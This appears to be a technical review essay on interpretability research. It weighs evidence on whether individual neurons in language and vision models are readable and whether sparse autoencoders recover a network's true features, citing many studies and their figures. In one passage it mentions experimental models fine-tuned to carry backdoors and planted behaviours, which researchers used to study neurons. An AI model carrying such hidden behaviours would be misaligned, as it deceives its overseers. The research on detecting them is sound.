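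A description can score fairly high and still miss half of what activates a neuron. Suppose a neuron is fully active on ten words in every hundred, five of them months and five of them boats. A description that mentions only months, but predicts those perfectly, scores about 0.69.

Most real descriptions did much worse. Nick Cammarata, who started the project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, recalls in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Anthropic researchers who rated the neurons of a one-layer language model by hand in 2023 gave the median neuron 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* had slightly more encouraging results. It reported what looked like single-purpose neurons in the middle layers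 of language models, such as one for Python code, but much heavier superposition in the first quarter of the layers.

A description of a neuron can also fit one collection of texts and fail on another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT-base, a language model trained without labels and not fine-tuned. They ran sentences from four sources through it and read the ten that most strongly activated a given neuron. In questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 seemed to detect the meaning of song titles. In Wikipedia passages, it seemed to detect historical events, or sentences that open with a date. In novels, the top sentences described people pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets.

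Two annotators then judged 87 sets of ten sentences without being told which were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. But they also found one in 82% of the sets from random directions in activation space. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and each source occupies its own region, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction within a source will be similar.

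The warning about data sets is sound, but the comparison with random directions is weaker evidence against neurons than it seems. These "neurons" were coordinates of the final layer's output, not hidden units of an MLP block. No activation function acts on those coordinates one at a time, so there was little reason to expect them to be more meaningful than other directions.

In 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested how well people could read single units in vision models. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and images that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new images would activate it more. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine models, most of them trained with labels. None of the newer models was easier to read than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), and some were harder. Neither larger models nor larger training sets helped.

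### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reopened the question, in work that first appeared in November 2025. They looked for the smallest set of neurons that could account for a given behaviour, starting with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that had had no fine-tuning. In their main test the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". Let m be the difference between its scores for the right and wrong verbs. The researchers pick a set of neurons C, set all the others to their average activation, and compute

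faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every neuron set to its average. If m is 4 for the whole model, 0 with everything averaged and 3.8 with only C left alone, the faithfulness is 0.95. They also ran the reverse test, averaging only the neurons in C to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect result on both tests. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had favoured the autoencoders partly because they used the outputs of MLP blocks as "neurons". Switching to the hidden units, which unlike the outputs have an activation function, made the neuron circuits about a hundred times smaller. A more accurate way of estimating each neuron's contribution eliminated the remaining difference in size.

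The figure of 200 is less surprising than it sounds, because setting the other neurons to their averages preserves whatever the test sentences have in common. Those sentences all follow a few templates, so the 200 neurons have to represent only what varies, which is whether the subject is singular or plural.

A small circuit isn't necessarily readable, either. To study this, Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of the same model, which its developer fine-tuned after pretraining, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The circuit had 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations in five of the groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. With the Texas group suppressed, for example, the model named the capitals of other states.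 A single neuron from the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. These results are good evidence that some neurons have a recognisable role in the computation, but they provide little information about the other 234. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

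### One main job

Cammarata made the much broader claim in his essay that most neurons were readable all along and that the famous evidence for superposition had been misread. He had helped make that evidence famous as a co-author of the 2020 article *Zoom In*.

Part of his case is a retrained InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret. He trained it again at the same size and on the same data, with later architectural improvements meant to help deep layers learn, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Single neurons covered many kinds of car in the small versions and specific kinds in the large ones. If superposition were the explanation, a network short of neurons would pack unrelated things together. All of these networks learned from labels, however,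 so they don't show what training without labels does.

Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an account of the essay in the Chinese technology press, describes a harsher test. Cammarata cut an early InceptionV1 layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten were readable, and one had taken over the function of ten separate curve detectors. The result is striking, but an early layer may be the wrong place to look for superposition, because curves are common in photographs and, in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, only rare features go into superposition.

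Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He describes these audits as preliminary. The model's developer also fine-tuned it after pretraining.

The poles come from the design of the neurons in most current language models. Such a neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, a gate g and a second value u, and its activation is

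a = SiLU(g) · u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

With g = 2, the activation is about 5.3 when u = 3 and about −5.3 when u = −3. Cammarata counts the two signs, or poles, separately. That's defensible because later layers can distinguish the signs, but it makes the standard easier to meet. In the four-feature toy network, h₁ is positive for feature 1 and negative for feature 2, so each pole represents exactly one feature. The network would therefore meet the standard, even though it is a textbook case of superposition.

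Even activations of the same sign can come from two different situations. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) note in *GLUScope* that g and u can each be positive or negative, and that the four combinations sometimes have quite different functions. The activation is positive when g and u are both positive, but also when both are negative (g = −2 and u = −3 give about 0.7). Activations with negative g tend to be weak, because SiLU never goes below about −0.28, so a reader who looks only at strong activations will mostly miss them.

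Cammarata says his 90% depends partly on how much a weak activation should count. One neuron in his examples fires strongly for Trump and weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another fires strongly for the Titanic and weakly for other voyages and steam engines. Lowering the threshold brings in more of these weaker responses, though in his experience they are mostly related to what the neuron mainly responds to.

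The other question is what counts as one thing. According to Leiphone, Cammarata's team now interprets the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes. Foxes' pointed faces, jets of water and the fronts of cars excite it, and round things make its activation negative. In language models, Cammarata traces many odd combinations to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends its role from one pattern to related ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

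Watching a neuron grow is better evidence than inventing a link afterwards, and "diy" does connect the other two. But with enough steps, a person can connect almost any two things. In another example that Leiphone relays, a neuron goes from rapeseed flowers to yellow objects, balls, dogs in flower fields and broccoli. Someone who knew only that it began with rapeseed could hardly have predicted the broccoli. *NeuronScope* (2026) takes the opposite view, that many neurons in language models mix several meanings. It splits a neuron's activity into separate components before describing them. In three open-weight models, these descriptions have higher correlation scores than single-pass ones.

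For the same reason, the figures of 1.7% in 2023 and 90% in 2026 can't be compared directly. The models and tools improved, but the criterion also changed, from predicting activations to judging whether a pole's activations belong together. The human experiments are also a reason for caution. Leiphone reports that more than 99% of the neurons in the last layer of ConvNeXt, a modern image classifier, are readable with Cammarata's methods, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues found modern classifiers no easier for people to interpret than InceptionV1. These results measure different things, because Zimmermann's participants had to predict which of two new images would activate a unit more, while Cammarata's team judged whether a neuron had a clear explanation.

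### Predicting when a neuron fires

Testing whether a description predicts new activations avoids some of the argument over what counts as one thing. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (November 2026) used this test in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study to the essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another language model fine-tuned after pretraining. In this mixture-of-experts model, the MLP neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few experts.

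They first checked how much the weak activations matter. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every pass raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Neurons had most of their effect when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

Next, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output. They then grouped the neuron's strong activations into "modes" by the role each activation played. A neuron that fires for both Colorado and tornadoes, for example, might have two modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for the vast majority of their effect, though the team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

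AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested. A judge model given only the description could tell passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, the researchers replaced a neuron's activations with those the judge predicted word by word. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron that a replacement could repair. A model could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

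These are harder tests than asking whether a list of examples looks coherent. The writing test is the most impressive, since a description that misidentified what a neuron responds to would be unlikely to lead to record activations. The test behind the 95% figure is less demanding. Random text is rarely about Colorado or anything near it, so a vague description such as "places in the western United States" could also do well. All of the tests concentrate on strong activations. Tigges and colleagues justify this by the small rise in loss, but 2.9% is an average over ordinary text and could hide rare cases where weak activations matter more.

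inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objected that the ablation figures came from only one model. The post reports a similar test on 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion weights, with the rise in loss fixed at 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary "dense" models, which have no experts, the larger models could do with a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed for each token went up:

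| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The study counts neurons and doesn't test whether anyone can describe them, so it doesn't bear on Cammarata's 90% claim. (inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of that claim.) It does undermine the idea that sparsity makes a large model easy to read. Explaining a single prediction of the largest Gemma would mean considering 286,000 neurons, even if each had a perfect one-line description. Arora and colleagues found only 200 neurons because theirs had to explain one choice between two verb forms, while the 286,000 have to preserve everything the model predicts about ordinary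 text.

inneratom-ai also questioned the 92.2% itself. Besides the experts that the router chooses, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that is always on, and Tigges and colleagues left its neurons alone. With those included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together brings the share needed down to 12%.

Experts may also look cleaner than they are because the router sorts their inputs. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons responded to a narrow range of tokens only when measured on the tokens the router had sent them. The neurons appeared nearly as selective when k-means sorted the tokens instead, so much of the apparent order in these models came from the sorting. Nobody has yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, and the result may differ because that model's router depends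 much less on which token it receives.

The other evidence on experts is mixed. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026) used probes restricted to a few neurons and found that expert neurons were consistently less polysemantic than neurons in dense models. The difference was larger when the router chose fewer experts. Cammarata, however, found the two kinds of model roughly similar.

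The choice of data set also remains a problem. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argued that the Goodfire results depend on which texts the researchers used, and suggested trying patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts and jailbreaks. Neuron 221 in BERT had seemed clear until someone changed the source of the sentences. A corpus of 10 billion tokens is far more varied than a set of Quora questions, but people mostly want to read a model's neurons to predict what it will do in situations that are rare in any corpus.

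### What a neuron adds

All the descriptions so far concern what excites a neuron. What the neuron does to the output is a separate matter, and it may be simpler. Each neuron adds

a · w

to the residual stream. Its activation a depends on the input, but w is a list of weights that stays the same after training. Very different inputs can therefore make a neuron add the same thing.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that fires for a question about a password cracker and for a question about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds "John". The password cracker is called John the Ripper, and the fourth Gospel is attributed to John. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged only by its inputs, and an automated description of what activates it doesn't mention the name.

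Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to read what neurons add. It estimates how a small change at some layer affects the words a model later produces, averaged over many positions in text. This lets it turn a vector like w into a list of words. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of the network.

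The 1% is an important result. It shows that w seldom blends unrelated concepts, at least as far as the J-lens can read it, but not that 99% of neurons have one meaning, because it counts cases rather than neurons. Since w is fixed, a neuron can't add "John" in one sentence and "boat" in the next unless its sign changes, and a change of sign wouldn't count as adding two things at once. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy estimates from some positions corrupt the lens's average, and they propose an improved version of the lens.

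Looking at outputs explains why Cammarata's tool had reported unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron. The tool examined only the text before each activation, and the neuron was often responding to "boat" coming next. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) had already suggested that neurons which promote one particular next token might not be subject to the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues described, because their effect is the same whatever the surrounding text.

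How much a description of what excites a neuron differs from a description of what it does seems to depend on the neuron's layer. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) compared neurons' input and output weights in 12 models. In the early-middle layers, most of the neurons with a clear pattern add more of what they detect, while later layers tend to have more neurons that subtract it. A description based only on what excites a subtracting neuron would get its effect backwards.

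The better description depends on what it is for. The John neuron is easy to read as a contribution to an answer, but it is useless for detecting conversations about password cracking because it also fires for the Gospels. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by both their inputs and their outputs and used them to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model with the neurons worked about as well as steering it with trained methods.

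Shone and Dunlap found that facts were spread over many neurons. They usually had to change a lot of neurons before a model got a fact wrong, though those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. So a neuron can be readable and still account for only a small part of how a model represents a fact.

Except for Arora and colleagues' verb circuits, the main 2026 results on language models come from models fine-tuned after pretraining, so there is some doubt about how much of their structure came from training without labels. In one case study, Shone and Dunlap compared models' neurons before and after fine-tuning and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had from pretraining. But these were experimental models that researchers had fine-tuned to have backdoors and other planted behaviours, which takes far less training than turning a pretrained model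 into a chat assistant.

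## Do sparse autoencoders recover a network's own features?

If a network stores its features in overlapping directions, researchers who read its neurons one at a time will miss many of those features. They can instead search for the directions by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the first network's activations.

Let x be the activations of one layer at one token. The encoder compares x with a large number of learned patterns wᵢ and gives each a strength:

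fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

The decoder then adds up learned directions dᵢ, each of length 1, in those amounts:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)dᵢ

Training adjusts the patterns, the directions and the constants bᵢ and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

averaged over many tokens. The left-hand term is the usual reconstruction error. The right-hand term charges for every active entry, so most strengths are 0 for any one token. Some newer versions enforce sparsity with a rule instead. TopK keeps the K largest strengths for each token and sets the rest to 0, and BatchTopK applies the same limit to a whole batch of tokens at once.

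The directions form a dictionary, which usually has many more entries than the layer has neurons. Researchers call each entry a feature, but the name is accurate only if the entry matches something in the network.

A sparsity penalty might pick out the right dictionary when reconstruction error alone can't. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the network adds (1, 0) to their activations when a text is in French and (0, 1) when it is about cooking. A dictionary with those two directions represents a French text with a strength of 1. A dictionary turned by 45 degrees reconstructs the text just as well, but it needs a strength of 0.71 on each of its two directions, so the penalty, which is the sum of the strengths, is 1.41 instead of 1.

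The same penalty can also favor entries that don't match the network's own features. A French text about cooking has activations (1, 1), which give a penalty of 2 in the correct dictionary. If there is room for a third entry pointing halfway between the other two, the penalty falls to 1.41. A large dictionary therefore tends to gain an entry for French cooking, even though the network built that combination from two separate features.

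An SAE is itself an unsupervised learner, similar to the method that Olshausen and Field applied to patches of photographs, but with activations in place of pixels. The identifiability problem therefore applies to SAEs too. Activations alone don't determine a dictionary, and the sparsity penalty assumes that only a few of the network's features are active at a time.

### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

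Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, first tried to avoid a second network by training language models whose own neurons were sparse. The neurons were still polysemantic, meaning that they mixed meanings, and the researchers worked out why. Their explanation can be shown with a model that has a single on-off neuron and sees four equally likely contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires for one context, the model predicts that context's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ log 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires for either of two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Training to predict text can therefore favour a polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

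They then trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons that had been trained to predict text and not fine-tuned. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 features, and they mostly analyzed one with 4,096.

One of its features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No neuron does anything similar. The researchers found only one neuron with any Arabic script among its 20 strongest examples, and only one of those examples contained it. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and holding it at its maximum made the model produce Arabic script after a list of numbers.

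This agreement is good evidence that the feature is the network's own. The SAE is trained without any information about how later parts of the network use the activations, so training could not have selected for a feature that both responds to Arabic and promotes it.

Bricken and colleagues chose such features because they were easy to test, but they also examined random ones. In the blind rating, the median feature scored 12 out of 14 and the median neuron scored 0. The rater was one of the researchers, and the examples came evenly from weak and strong activations. That is a harder standard than the one behind the favourable 2026 results for neurons, which mostly concern strong activations. In an automated test, a language model used a description of what activates a feature to pick out the tokens that the feature promotes. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared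 with 50% for guessing.

To measure how much the dictionary leaves out, the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. The model kept 79% of the layer's improvement to its predictions, and 94.5% with the largest dictionary.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Claude 3 Sonnet is a commercial language model that Anthropic pretrained on text and then fine-tuned. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

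Many of the live features were far more abstract than a script. One responds to a misspelled variable name in Python, C or Scheme, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responds to division by zero and to invalid inputs. When Templeton and colleagues held this feature at three times its usual maximum, the model produced an error message for correct code. When they set it to a large negative value, the model gave the output that faulty code would have produced without the fault. Another feature responds to functions that perform addition. When they held it at five times its maximum, the model treated a function that multiplies 1 by 2 as addition and answered 3.

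These interventions show that the directions affect the output as their descriptions suggest. But the interventions used strengths several times higher than any the model produces by itself, so they are weaker evidence about the feature's role in ordinary text. The researchers also removed features that were active at their natural strengths. In a passage where a character says he wants to be alone, two of the features that contributed most to the prediction "sad" represented sadness and wanting to be alone.

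For 82% of a random sample of features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so the SAE was not simply rediscovering individual neurons. It could still have been finding groups of neurons, because a feature produced by a hundred neurons together would correlate only weakly with each one.

The dictionaries were also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, even in a dictionary of 34 million features. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it appears in text. They estimated that capturing a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion live features.

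### A different seed, a different dictionary

If an SAE recovers a fixed list of features, training it again should give the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using Pythia 160M, a small language model trained only to predict text. They trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights.

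An SAE's features have no natural order, so the researchers first had to pair the features of one SAE with those of another. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. This similarity is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. They ran the algorithm once on the encoder patterns and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never have a similarity close to 0.7.

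Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same network and data, changing only the random seed, and found that they learned different features. Two SAEs trained on Pythia shared only 42% of their features. In Llama 3 8B, a much larger language model, SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30%. Even when nine SAEs were trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

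Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to articles and similar words in legal language, and its description scored 0.91. The closest feature in the other SAE was a vague one for punctuation and short words, which scored 0.46. On average, though, features that appeared in more of the SAEs had better descriptions.

If a network has far more features than an SAE's dictionary has entries, two SAEs could each find a different selection of real features. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The features that appeared in all nine SAEs tended to be those that are active most often, which fits, since there are many rare features to choose from. But if the set of features is fixed, larger dictionaries should cover more of it and overlap more with each other, whereas Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as dictionaries grew. Their finding is hard to reconcile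 with a fixed set unless that set is vastly larger than any dictionary so far.

Agreement also depends on how the SAEs are trained. SAEs trained with the older penalty on total strength agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of GPT-2 that used this penalty and smaller dictionaries had found over 90% agreement. Longer training also increased agreement. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many different solutions training can reach, rather than to a lack of information in the activations. They conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activation space but doesn't provide a complete list of the features a model uses.

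Curved features could add to the disagreement between SAEs. A dictionary of straight directions can represent a circle of months or a curve of character counts only by splitting it into pieces, and two SAEs may split it in different places.

Changing the size of the dictionary also changes the features. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary split into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Other features in the larger dictionaries, such as those for earthquakes, had no equivalent in the smallest. According to Paulo and Belrose, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) showed that an SAE trained on another SAE's features can break them down further, so the features aren't basic units.

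Splitting can damage the more general feature. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words that begin with L and another for the word "lion". The penalty is lower if the lion feature also represents the initial L than if both features activate, so the general feature stays off for "lion". This is the same problem as in the French cooking example, and researchers call it feature absorption. The description "words beginning with L" would here fit every strong example of the general feature, even though the feature doesn't activate on "lion".

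In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how common such gaps are. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 passages that activate the feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those also activated the feature. The SAE had about a million features and was trained on the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a language model pretrained on text. Of 1,347 features that were easy to interpret, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human judges found that the new passages that failed to activate a feature were nearly as similar to the original examples as other real examples were.

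That makes only about 6% of the interpretable features unreliable. But Tian and colleagues could test just a fifth or so of the features they sampled, because the rest were too rare or stopped responding when their own examples were shortened. Larger dictionaries did worse on average.

### Features with known answers

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from features they chose themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them in random amounts. They then trained four types of SAE, setting each to the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time. They counted a true feature as recovered if any direction in the SAE's dictionary had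 a similarity of more than 0.8 with it.

In one version of the data, all features were equally common. In the other, their frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 activations to 1 in 300,000, which is closer to real text.

| Type of SAE | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, varied frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

JumpReLU learns a threshold below which a feature stays off, and Matryoshka arranges its dictionary in a hierarchy. When all features occurred equally often, BatchTopK recovered 3 of 3,200, yet BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka each explained about 67% of the variance or slightly more. When their frequencies varied, all four types of autoencoder explained 71%.

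An SAE can reconstruct well with the wrong directions because it has so many to choose from. The best of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with any given vector, which accounts for 12% of the vector's squared length. The next direction accounts for a similar share of what is left, and so on. After 20 directions, little may remain, even if none of them is a true feature.

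When features vary in frequency, an SAE can explain most of the variance by finding only the most common 9% of them, which account for almost 60% of all the activity. All four types of SAE found the common features and missed nearly all of the rare ones, which matches the missing London boroughs. This is a problem because people often want SAEs to detect rare behaviour.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on each activation. Its perfect score also shows that the task was possible, at least when the features were equally frequent. But active features were more densely packed in this test, with one for every 5 dimensions, than in the SAEs the same researchers trained on Gemma 2 2B, which had one for every 7 to 29. The true features were also independent of one another, unlike those of language. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again did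 best.

So an SAE can fail completely to find the true features and still get a respectable reconstruction score. We can't tell from the synthetic test how often this happens in real networks, because the result depends heavily on the type of SAE and how the features are distributed.

### Transformers that have learned nothing

Researchers usually judge an SAE by its reconstruction and its automated description scores. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether these description scores depend on the network having learned anything. They compared Pythia models trained to predict text, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, with the same models before training and with versions whose weights were replaced by random numbers of the same average size and spread. For each SAE, a language model described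 100 features and then used the descriptions to predict which tokens in new text would activate them.

In many settings, random transformers scored close to trained ones. The gap was clear in the smallest model but narrow in the largest. Scores fell to chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so the vectors for two occurrences of "cat" were unrelated.

The control points to the explanation. In an ordinary random transformer, each token still has its own fixed vector, and a feature that responds to the word "cat" has a short and perfectly accurate description. More generally, suppose the input to a layer is a sum of a few directions eⱼ in amounts zⱼ. If the layer multiplies by a random matrix W, its output is

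W Σⱼ zⱼeⱼ = Σⱼ zⱼ(Weⱼ)

The directions have changed, but an SAE can still find the same few amounts. Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data through small random networks with non-linear layers. The outputs were about equally easy to represent sparsely whether or not the inputs were sparse, so random layers may also add some apparent structure.

The SAE is correct in these cases, because the word "cat" really is present in the random network's activations. But the comparison shows that a high description score isn't enough to conclude that training produced the feature. Heap and colleagues did find that the features of trained and random networks differ. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, with 0 meaning that the feature responds to a single token. The entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but mostly stayed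 low in random ones.

Bricken and colleagues had seen the same difference by eye. After shuffling the weights of their one-layer model, they found many features for single tokens and others that responded to arbitrary parts of contexts such as computer code, but no richer ones. Nothing about random weights would make a misspelled variable and a division by zero share a direction. Heap and colleagues also cite a chess study in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

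Even so, entropy is a rough measure of abstraction. The control with fresh random vectors had high entropy throughout, although its features meant nothing.

### Dictionaries that can barely learn

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead of the network. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, along with three restricted versions. The first froze the decoder's directions at random values. The second let each direction move, but only while its similarity to its random starting point stayed at least 0.8. The third froze the encoder's patterns at random values, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.

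They compared the versions on the standard tests. In the probing test, a classifier has to detect a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from the single most relevant feature. In the editing test, researchers swap feature values between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. These are the results for BatchTopK on a middle layer of Gemma:

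| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder nearly frozen | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's summary reports that the restricted versions match trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, while the trained SAEs score 0.72 on both. The restricted scores come from the best version for each test, and no single version matches the trained SAE on everything. Across both models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, though the gaps in probing and editing are often small. Since partly random directions can reach 0.73 on editing, the trained SAEs' score of 0.72 is much less impressive.

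The restricted versions are also less random than their names suggest. Two of them have a fully trained encoder, and the encoder determines which texts activate a feature. So it is not very surprising that features with a nearly frozen decoder got a description score of 0.88, against 0.90 for the trained SAE. Freezing the encoder is the better test of descriptions, and it lowered scores substantially. Only about 30% of features with a frozen encoder scored above 0.7.

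The nearly frozen decoder can still partly align with true features. A unit vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 in any direction perpendicular to that starting point. Its similarity to a true feature can therefore reach about 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such a vector has almost no chance of aligning closely with a given feature, but partial alignment may be enough for these tests.

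The paper's own measurements support the view that the learned part of the directions matters. With completely random, fixed directions, the editing score was 0.56. It rose to 0.68 when the directions could move but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to their starting values, which allows a learned component of at most 0.31. Lowering the limit to 0.8 raised the score to 0.73. A small amount of learning in the decoder therefore accounts for most of the difference.

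The editing test is also lenient because it uses known answers to train a mask that selects which features to swap. With more than 70,000 features available, training can select a set that moves the activations in the right direction even if no single feature represents "country". Probing has a similar weakness, since some feature in so large a dictionary will match almost any concept fairly well by chance.

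Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary SAEs are another case of lazy training. In one run, the SAE already explained 80% of the variance after 5% of training, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions were still close to their random starting points. If so, the starting point would affect the finished dictionary, which could help explain why different seeds give different features. They present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

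### Useful for what?

Two large studies in 2025 tested whether SAEs help with practical tasks, which is a separate question from whether they find true features. The results, which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Position*, were discouraging. Kantamneni and colleagues built classifiers for 113 concepts from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, for example to detect whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE features did no better than ones that used the activations directly, even when labels were scarce or noisy. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that several simpler methods detected them better than SAEs did. Fine-tuning a model or just asking it also worked better than increasing an SAE feature's activation for making the model talk about a chosen concept. Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded in March 2025 by giving SAE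 research a lower priority.

The classifier result is weak evidence about whether the features are real. Even a perfect dictionary might not improve classifiers, because a reconstruction can't contain more information about a token than the original activations. The dictionary would only make the same information easier for people to read.

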